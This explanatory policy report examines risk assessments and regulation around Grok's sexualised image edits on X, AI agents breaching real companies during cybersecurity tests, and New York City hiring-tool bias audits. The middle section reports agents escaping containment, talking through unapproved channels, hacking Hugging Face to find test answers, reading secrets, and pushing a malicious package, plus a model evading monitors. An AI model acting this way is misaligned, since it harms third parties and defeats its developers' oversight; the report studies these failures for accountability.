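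Other counts differ because they measured different things. The New York Times ran two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual. The Decoder reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The research group AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 images for *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). It found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them and people who looked 18 or younger in 2%. That 2% includes young people in ordinary clothes, whereas CCDH's 101 images, about 0.5% of its sample, were all sexualised.

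X first warned users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. The Grok account then posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards", which *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported on 3 January. The chatbot generates that account's posts, so the admission is weak evidence of what xAI's managers believed.

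X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January. Five days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. CREATe notes that this change applied to the Grok account on X, and that X had announced nothing about the separate chatbot or the underlying model. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still public on X, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that anyone with the direct link could still view pictures from deleted posts.

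### How X rated the risk in 2025

X's third yearly assessment, X (2025), covers July 2024 to June 2025. For each of 13 risks, X estimates probability and severity as if it had no safeguards. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone. X then scores its own safeguards and multiplies that score by the initial risk score to get the remaining risk, which it uses to set its priorities for the following year.

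| Risk | Probability | Severity | Risk before safeguards | Grade of safeguards | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist content | Likely | Very high | Critical | Defined | High |
| CSAM | Likely to almost certain | High | High | Managed | Low |
| Gender-based violence, including non-consensual nudity | Likely | High | High | Defined | Medium |
| Copyright infringement | Possible | Low | Low | Defined | Low |

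CSAM ended up in the same bottom priority tier as copyright infringement entirely because of the grade X gave its safeguards. "Managed" is a better grade than "defined". The main safeguard X describes for CSAM is hash matching. A hash is a digital fingerprint of a file, and X compares the pictures people upload with the fingerprints of known abuse images. This works well against old material that offenders keep reposting, but a picture Grok made a few seconds ago has no fingerprint on any list until somebody detects it. X also lists other scanning tools but has redacted parts of their description in the public version. These tools had not removed all the images that CCDH found.

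X's conclusion that CSAM's reach was moderate had a related weakness. It relied largely on CSAM's share of user reports over the previous year, and past reports can't show the effect of a feature that nobody has used yet.

X did discuss generative AI, writing that wider use of these tools made illegal images more likely, that people might spread them on X, and that its rules applied to AI content whatever its source. In this account, people make the images elsewhere and X's task is to catch them after upload. X made the same assumption in its first response in January, when it treated the user as the uploader.

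The assessment's section on gender-based violence came closer to anticipating the coming problem. X gave its safeguards there the lower grade because it had no proactive enforcement against non-consensual nudity and mostly waited for someone to report a picture. It had also seen incidents, on its own platform and elsewhere, in which generative AI made such abuse more likely. X recorded this gap in enforcement months before it launched a tool that could undress people in photographs.

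Legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) examined X's first three yearly reports and found that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. The 2023 report could hardly have done so, since xAI released Grok only that November, but the next two could have. The paper also criticises X for taking a narrow view of protecting minors, focused on age checks and minors' access to the platform. That focus can miss children who have never used X but whose photographs are edited by someone else.

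Vergnolle overstates one number when she writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 CSAM images. That figure is the middle of CCDH's range, and a sexualised picture of a child doesn't always meet the legal definition of abuse material. The European Commission refers more carefully to content that "may amount to" such material.

Outsiders can only partly check X's ratings because the public report omits most of the figures behind them. It also omits the measures X was considering against illegal content. In a separate dispute, a complainant requested an X risk report, and the Commission refused to assess whether it could be released. The European Ombudsman (2026) disagreed with the Commission's view that such reports can be presumed confidential, but the Commission had not changed its position when the Ombudsman closed the inquiry in February 2026.

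### The duty to assess a feature before launch

X's 2025 assessment describes the service as it stood around 30 June 2025, so it could not have covered an editing tool X launched in December. To address this problem, Article 34 of the DSA requires platforms to assess critical new features before deploying them. Article 35 then requires measures that fit the risks, and Article 42 covers the reports platforms must send to the authorities.

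X states in its 2025 report that all its products go through safety checks before deployment and that it follows a process for identifying features with a critical impact. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announces an investigation into whether X carried out a risk assessment for Grok's functions and submitted it before deploying them. X could have run its safety checks without producing a DSA report. It would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable, given what it wrote in its 2025 report about generative AI and gender-based violence.

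X may have a better argument about scope, because it is unclear whether the DSA covers a chatbot from another company. The DSA covers risks from a platform's service and "its related systems", and from the way people use the service. Its rules for platforms concern what they do with material that users provide, and CREATe notes that AI safety is clearly the focus of a different law, the AI Act. Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between the companies and found that Grok comes in three variants. She concludes that Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case.

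Vergnolle has the stronger case for the Grok account on X. The account replies to users with pictures that others on X can see and share. Even if the DSA did not cover the model that generates these pictures, it would cover their spread on the platform, because the dissemination of illegal content is the first risk listed in Article 34. The argument for exclusion is much stronger for Grok's own website and mobile app. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* notes that the DSA does not currently cover them and that harmful functions remained available there while pressure on X was growing. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, which searches for abuse images online, had found that people used the standalone app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. A platform assessment would have missed those images even if it had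 included everything Grok did on X.

X's position changed slightly in its 2026 report. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that X now acknowledges that AI features can lower the cost of producing "synthetic intimate imagery", but presents this mostly as a risk from content made elsewhere. That emphasis is strange after the events of January, although X has an obvious reason for caution, since the Commission could use an admission about Grok in its investigation.

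The Commission's treatment of other companies suggests that it will examine such choices closely. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026) reports that the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million after finding that it had relied on general information about e-commerce instead of examining its own service, including whether its recommendations promoted illegal products. X's passages on the "general uptake" of generative AI are open to the same objection. In a preliminary finding, the Commission also called Meta's assessment of children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not properly considered outside evidence.

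A second preliminary finding against Meta concerns scam advertisements, a risk the company did name. The European Commission notes in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly assessments, and that Meta had not sufficiently assessed tactics such as AI-generated impersonations of public figures. X also reported that its risks from illegal content were the same in 2025 as in 2024. An unchanged rating can be accurate, but it needs more support when the product has changed.

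### xAI's framework and the data protection assessment

The August 2025 Risk Management Framework from xAI, Grok's developer, focuses on malicious use with catastrophic results, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, and on loss of control over a model. Sexualised pictures of real people fit under neither. California's definition of catastrophic risk would also exclude them, because it requires mass casualties or enormous damage from a single incident. A model can therefore satisfy such a framework while harming thousands of people in separate incidents.

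That leaves such images to a developer's ordinary product safeguards. Vergnolle cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. She also points to lawsuits that accuse xAI of failing to install standard protections, though no court has yet ruled on those claims. The AI Act offered little help at the time because its FRIA applies only to certain deployers of high-risk systems, and the EU's ban on "nudification" tools did not take effect until December 2026.

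A DPIA was the assessment best suited to catching the problem because it centres on the people whose data a company processes, including anyone whose photograph a stranger submits to Grok. It would be hard to judge whether a tool that edits photographs of real people is proportionate without considering what happens when a user asks it to remove somebody's clothes.

X says its staff review every new project involving personal data. If they consider a project high-risk, the company writes a DPIA, which its data protection officer must sign before launch. The 2025 report gives no details of individual DPIAs, and X has removed the total number from the public version. The report cites an outside audit of the two years to May 2025, which found X's privacy programme in line with international standards. That period ended seven months before the editing feature appeared. The audit also examined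 the programme as a whole, which could be sound even if X made a bad decision about one product.

In September 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted its final guidance on how the two laws fit together. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), a platform that identifies systemic risks under the DSA will probably have to carry out a DPIA under the GDPR.

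The board links the DPIA to identifying a risk, and X identified CSAM as a high risk before safeguards and a low one afterwards. The more natural reading is that the low final score does not cancel the duty to carry out a DPIA. Under the GDPR, safeguards matter most later, when the controller decides whether the remaining risk is high enough that it must consult the authority. The DSA score also covers the spread of CSAM across X, not the risk to a person whose photograph Grok edits.

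The board's approach is less useful when the platform never identifies the risk. X's public reports up to 2025 contain no entry for pictures that Grok makes, so nothing in them would have prompted anyone to begin a DPIA. X still had to consider its GDPR duty, whatever its DSA team had written. But an omission from one document can easily carry over into the next if the same company decides the scope of both.

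### The open investigations

The Commission opened its case on 26 January 2026. Besides the question of a pre-launch report, it is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks from Grok, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* lists the relevant provisions as Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2). Particle.news' *EU Opens Formal DSA Probe Into X's Grok Over Sexualized Deepfakes* reports that X responded by citing its new restrictions on Grok and an earlier statement that it has zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation. The Commission considered those measures insufficient. In early December, Vergnolle still described the outcome as undecided. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine X up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

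Since March 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required platforms to assess the risk of illegal content. On 12 January 2026, Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into whether X's assessment was "suitable and sufficient" and whether X protected users from intimate image abuse and CSAM. The case originally also covered X's separate duties to children. Ofcom's October update, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), explains that some pornography behind age checks had remained accessible to unverified accounts under specific conditions. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom set aside the children's duties without making findings. It is still gathering evidence on illegal content and has not issued a provisional decision.

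Ireland's media regulator is also examining X's age checks. Coimisiún na Meán's *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code* (2026) announces a formal investigation, opened on 8 September, into whether they are ineffective. The Irish and British decisions concern different legal codes and possibly different versions of the age checks, and neither regulator has reached a finding, so the decisions are not opposite verdicts on the same safeguard. Neither decision settles anything about Grok, since Ofcom notes that the flaw it found was not directly related to the reports that started its case.

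The data protection cases concern the people in the photographs. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead EU authority for X, is examining whether the company had a lawful basis for processing their data, built in data protection by design, and carried out the required data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Privacy International's May 2026 account, *Collateral Damage*, quotes the inquiry's terms, which name X's Irish subsidiary, the same company that wrote the DSA assessment that left Grok out. Those terms make it harder for X to treat Grok as another company's responsibility, though an inquiry does not establish that X broke the law.

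Britain's ICO opened its own investigation in February. It is asking whether the processing was lawful, fair and transparent, and whether X considered the risks and put safeguards in place. Both data protection cases were still open when Privacy International wrote about them.

These investigations could end differently without contradicting each other. Ofcom might decide that X's assessment of illegal content satisfied a British platform duty, while the Irish authority finds that Grok had no lawful basis for editing a stranger's photograph. Under the EDPB's guidelines, authorities should consult each other when a case involves rules that another authority enforces, partly to avoid inconsistent decisions and partly because EU law restricts punishing a company twice for the same conduct.

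### A gap between the assessments

The table below sets the scope of each assessment against what Grok did on X.

| Assessment | What it examines | Did it cover pictures that Grok made on X? |
|---|---|---|
| X's yearly DSA assessment, 2025 | Systemic risks across X | No mention of Grok in the public text |
| DSA assessment before launch | The new feature | Unknown; the Commission is investigating whether X made one |
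| UK illegal content assessment | Illegal material on X in the UK | Unknown; Ofcom is investigating whether it was adequate |
| xAI's safety framework | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | No |
| DPIA | Use of people's photographs | Unknown; the Irish authority is investigating whether X met the duty |

X assessed what people might upload, and xAI's framework dealt with much larger disasters. Neither document covered pictures that X's own chatbot made and published, and on the public evidence, that gap accounts for most of the failure.

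X's low rating for CSAM does not directly contradict CCDH's estimate, because the two differ in date and system version. X described its platform in June 2025, and CCDH measured the output of a feature that did not exist until December. The comparison does count against the rating as a forecast, because the DSA requires platforms to consider foreseeable effects and X used the score to decide what to work on next. One of the unknown documents could also change the verdict. If X assessed the editing feature before launch and concluded that it would rarely produce sexualised images of real people, the January images would directly contradict that conclusion, because both concern the same feature and the same use.

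X had, however, assessed the risk of non-consensual nudity. It rated the remaining risk as medium, recorded that it had no proactive enforcement, and then released a tool that made the abuse easier. The assessment had already identified this weakness, so the people who approved the feature only needed to read it and act on it.

X also states that nobody should use the results of its DSA assessment for other regulatory or litigation purposes. A regulator is unlikely to feel bound by this. But anyone at X writing a DPIA for an image editor would have needed evidence like the assessment's note on non-consensual nudity.

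## AI agents that entered real systems during safety tests

AI developers usually test how well a model can attack computer systems before they release it, because the result helps them decide which safeguards it needs. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Testers switch off the public product's safeguards against hacking so they can measure the model's full ability. This is safe only if the model can't reach other people's computers. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed or confirmed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during such tests.

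### What happened

OpenAI's case was the most serious. In July, agents running on several of its models escaped a test environment that should have been closed to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company never meant to release. The agents left one another messages, shared what they found and entered Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own network.

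Tasks that looked impossible led to much of this behaviour. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (about 22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the break-in.

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and Anthropic then searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found among 141,006 test runs. According to the prompts, Anthropic's model Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude entered the real company's systems and accessed several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. In the third, Claude broke into a company's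 application and then stopped on its own. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts its first search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had entered another company's systems. It blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing firm (quoted in Willison, 2026), and told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective. In September Google confirmed that Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May, also during an Irregular test. The models reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

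| Developer | How the model reached the internet | What it entered | The developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It exploited unknown flaws in a closed environment | Hugging Face, plus accounts on other services | Misaligned behaviour and weak containment |
| Anthropic | Connection left open by mistake | Several outside organisations, in four incidents | At first an operational failure, later also misalignment |
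| Meta | Connection left open by mistake | One company | Misconfiguration by the testing firm |
| Google | Test apparently misconfigured | Three companies | Confirmed the reported events |

Irregular also built the environments in the Anthropic cases. Developers hire outside testers partly to get an independent view, but when several developers hire the same firm, the same mistake can occur at all of them. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company knew the connection was open until July, so it was an uncovered risk.

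### Two verdicts on the same runs

In July Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test set-up was mainly at fault and Claude had behaved more or less as its instructions implied. In September it concluded that the models had been misaligned, in that they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and took harmful actions to finish a narrow task. Both judgments concern the same models in the same runs, so they come close to directly contradicting each other. Anthropic resolved this by withdrawing its July claim.

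The July verdict relied heavily on Claude's written reasoning, which often described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic took this as evidence of what the model believed. For the September assessment, researchers restarted the runs from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the malicious package, kept attacking even when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

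Reruns also undermined the most reassuring finding from July, that the newest model had decided to stop. On most reruns, the same model carried on attacking, so the original result may have been luck. The finding had made Anthropic cautiously optimistic, but the company had also warned in July that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

Two entries in the incident monitor of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, contradict each other about whether an AI model caused harm during testing. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) records that no damage occurred. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) records that the model altered another company's internal systems and classifies this as harm to property. Both entries contain AI-written text, and the OECD says neither represents its official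 view. Anyone counting harmful AI incidents from this database would still get a different total depending on which entry they used.

### Which assessment should have caught it

Frontier safety frameworks cover cyberattacks, but their thresholds mostly concern what an attacker could do with a model. xAI's framework has a similar focus on catastrophic misuse. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI had not given any model that rating when its agents entered Hugging Face. This approach is somewhat circular, because a developer runs the test to find out whether a model is dangerous enough to need strong containment, but a model that dangerous already needs it during the test.

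A break-in at one company also falls far short of what OpenAI's framework defines as severe harm, so an assessor could have applied the definition correctly and still left the break-in out.

Anthropic's problem had more to do with which teams knew about the risks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's large security programme that spring overlooked evaluations, especially those in outside firms' environments. The company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its alignment researchers had already described milder forms of both behaviours in published reports. One model had inappropriately searched for user credentials, and another had reasoned its way into price-fixing in a business simulation. Those findings could have given anyone planning security for a hacking test a reason not to rely on a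 single unchecked setting.

Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release alignment audits also gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a hacking exercise that could not be solved within its scope and that contained signs of both simulation and reality.

After the break-in, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the same evaluation to test whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July break-in, tried to attack it in 56% of trials, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. If OpenAI had run even a rough version of this test earlier, it would probably have seen the problem, though the right test is much easier to design after the event.

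OpenAI had also received more direct warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. When the same activity caused an outage in July, the leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The company rebuilt the affected software and resumed its tests, and by 8 July the agents were online again.

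The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses this kind of failure. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show they comply with the AI Act, though Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Signatories must assess the risks of cyberattacks and of losing control of a model. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), they must also assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. If someone had owned the risk of escape, the team in May would have had somebody to tell, but that person might not have stopped the tests.

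California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of this risk. But the law's high threshold for "catastrophic" excludes most break-ins.

### Which incidents companies must report

Incident rules apply after an assessment has failed. New York's RAISE Act adds a duty for large frontier developers from 1 January 2027. Data protection and breach laws bind the company whose systems the model entered.

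| Rules | Reportable incident | Deadline | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving the model, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days after learning of the model's role in a cybersecurity breach; 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from compromised model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
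| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, in terms close to California's | 72 hours | The state's AI office in its Department of Financial Services |
| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after the controller becomes aware, where feasible | Data protection authority; the people affected, if the risk to them is high |
| California breach law | Unauthorised acquisition of certain unencrypted personal data | 30 days after discovery, with limited exceptions | Affected residents; the Attorney General if there are more than 500 |

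The Code of Practice fits the Hugging Face break-in best, because its category of cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, so its initial report would be due by 25 July. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, so its initial report would be due by 29 July. It notified Irregular and began contacting the affected companies on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. That account mentions no regulator, although Anthropic could have filed a confidential report.

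SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report. Nobody was hurt, and the provision on deception probably does not apply because the company found no attempt by Claude to conceal what it did. OpenAI's case is closer to being reportable, because its agents got around the company's controls and communicated through unapproved channels. Someone would still have to show that this was deception aimed at OpenAI and that it materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The law also excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, but not hacking of its own network. The same event could therefore be reportable to the EU within five days but not to California at all, and the two results would not contradict each other because the laws' definitions differ.

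All these deadlines start when someone notices the incident. Anthropic discovered its January incident in August, about seven months later. The difference between New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline is trivial compared with that delay. Better monitoring of tests would have led to a much earlier report than a shorter deadline would have.

The companies whose systems were entered face the same difficulty. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's July account, the two it had reached had not noticed the intrusion. If the exposed rows included personal data covered by the GDPR, the 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach probably started when Anthropic told them. Hugging Face did detect its intruder and disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI disclosed its role. A report filed by Hugging Face that week could have described the damage without naming the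 source. The Commission has proposed a single EU reporting point for several kinds of incident, but that would not have identified the source.

None of these reporting duties would have kept a model inside its test environment. In an August letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations for frontier models. The containment requirements are the most useful of these because they would apply before a model tries to get out.

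### Whether the AI Act covers the tests

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on AI models before they reach the market. Anthropic describes its incidents as part of tests it regularly runs before release, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. On a plain reading, the exemption seems to cover this activity. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that legal experts raised this objection in October.

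According to people familiar with the Commission's thinking, the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act offers some support for this. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use, and including development would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and that definition does not easily fit a model that accidentally reaches real systems from a simulation.

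The Commission could also reply that an exemption for work before release is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) attributed the break-in to Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which implies that Sol was already on the market. This reply is weaker because the internal model drove the main attack. Sol agents had a smaller part, which included copying private test data into a public dataset.

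The threat of fines may also make developers look less hard for incidents, and Anthropic found its own only because it searched for them. But testers remove a model's safeguards at this stage, so a full exemption would leave some of the riskiest use of the model outside the Act. The Act is probably best read as allowing dangerous tests but requiring developers to assess what happens if containment fails. No court has yet ruled on this.

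The Commission has moved slowly. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that reporting, the AI Office found both companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent them requests for information. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

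### Where two assessors agreed

On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published the results of a test of the same kind of capability. It had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its last run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the results support OpenAI's own rating of the two Astra models as Critical for cybersecurity.

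A model qualifies for this rating if it meets either of OpenAI's two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's main evidence for GPT-6 Astra bears on the first condition, since OpenAI's experts had the model attack a hardened web browser and operating system. Zero Energy bears more on the second, because the model had to find its own way through a whole network.

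The two verdicts are comparable because OpenAI had published its threshold, so an outsider could judge results against the same wording. Both teams also measured the model's abilities without the public product's default restrictions. They used different targets, which strengthens the agreement in this case because a model that had merely seen one team's test material in training would be unlikely to do well on both. The facial recognition tests in Essex lacked a common standard because nobody had agreed beforehand how large a gap between ethnic groups would count.

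The model succeeded in all 12 independent attempts, so its true success rate on this network is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. The result is weaker evidence about other networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A network without defenders is arguably not a fully hardened target, so the test supports the Critical rating but would not establish it alone.

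Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, with more mixed results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate on Irregular's hard challenges, which use real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, "Elite". These results are compatible with a Critical rating, which does not require a model to succeed every time, but they suggest that some targets remain out of reach.

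### What "Critical" settles under the laws

The rating has its clearest effect through SB 53, which holds developers to the frameworks they publish. Once OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, the state could enforce the company's promise of safeguards during development and before release. It can be unclear what such promises require. In February, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law with an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied it and, according to Fortune (2026), said its safety report for that model clarified ambiguous wording in the framework.

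Catastrophic risk under SB 53 depends on how likely the harm is, and so on the safeguards as well as the model. A Critical rating is therefore not a finding of catastrophic risk. It is also not a reportable incident in California or New York, because nothing has happened yet. In the EU, signatories of the Code of Practice set their own risk levels, but the AI Office can find their assessments inadequate. A Critical rating would make it very difficult for OpenAI to submit an assessment that treated cyberattacks as a minor risk.

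The agreement also does not cover whether Astra was safe to release. OpenAI decided its safeguards were sufficient and released the model on 3 September, two days after announcing the Critical rating. The institute tested Astra with those safeguards switched off, so its results cannot confirm or contradict that decision. OpenAI's own evidence is mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and other protections back up those refusals. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to.

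OpenAI describes Astra as the first model it has designated Critical, and Astra took no part in the Hugging Face break-in. The research model that led the attack therefore had not been designated Critical, although its agents had found previously unknown flaws and used them against real companies without human direction.

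## Hiring tools that pass a bias audit and still face discrimination claims

The UK's AI Security Institute could check OpenAI's Critical rating because OpenAI had published its threshold. New York City requires employers to publish measurements of bias in their hiring software, but it has never set a threshold for how much bias is acceptable. An employer that publishes its audit has therefore met this duty whatever the results, and a rejected applicant can still sue over the same tool.

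### What Local Law 144 covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from screening people with an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Enforcement began in July 2023. The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if that output substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. It applies to jobs based at least part-time in a New York City office, remote jobs attached to one, and employment agencies in the city.

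The city's rules define "substantially assist" narrowly, to mean that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A recruiter who gives the software's score the same weight as an interview falls outside the law, even if the score decides many close cases. The law also protects only people who have applied for a specific job or are up for promotion, so a tool that searches old résumés for people to invite to apply needs no audit.

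The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city doesn't approve auditors. A vendor may commission an audit for its customers, but the employer is responsible for making sure one exists.

The employer must then publish the audit date, the date it began using the tool, the source of the data, the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, and the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each group. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

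### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%). White applicants have the highest rate, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women.

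If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. This comparison can miss a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 150 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate.

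Local Law 144 sets no passing ratio, and according to the city's guidance, it does not require an employer to do anything in response to the results. In another of the guidance's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. The law would allow an employer to publish that number and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination might prohibit its use, and Local Law 144 expressly preserves candidates' right to sue.

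The 0.8 figure comes from federal guidance and is not a pass mark set by the city. New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) describes the city's calculations as consistent with section 1607.4 of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978. Under that section's four-fifths rule, agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, so a smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few people.

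In the city's first example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, just below four-fifths. The group is so small that selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Because these women make up less than 2% of the data, the auditor may leave out their ratio if the summary gives a reason, the number of applicants and the selection rate.

### How pooled data can hide a disparity

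An audit may combine records from several employers that use the same tool. The invented example below has two employers, each with 1,000 applicants.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 400 of 800 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 120 of 200 (60%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 0.96 |

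Employer A selects women at three-fifths of the rate for men, a gap far too large to be due to chance with this many applicants. In the pooled data, men have a slightly lower rate than women, because most of the women applied to Employer B, which selects a higher share of applicants of both sexes.

Pooling data across employers can also produce a disparity that doesn't exist at any individual employer. Suppose Employer C selects 20% of men and 20% of women, and Employer D selects 60% of each. If 800 women and 200 men apply to C, and 200 women and 800 men apply to D, the pooled selection rates are 28% for women and 52% for men, a ratio of 0.54.

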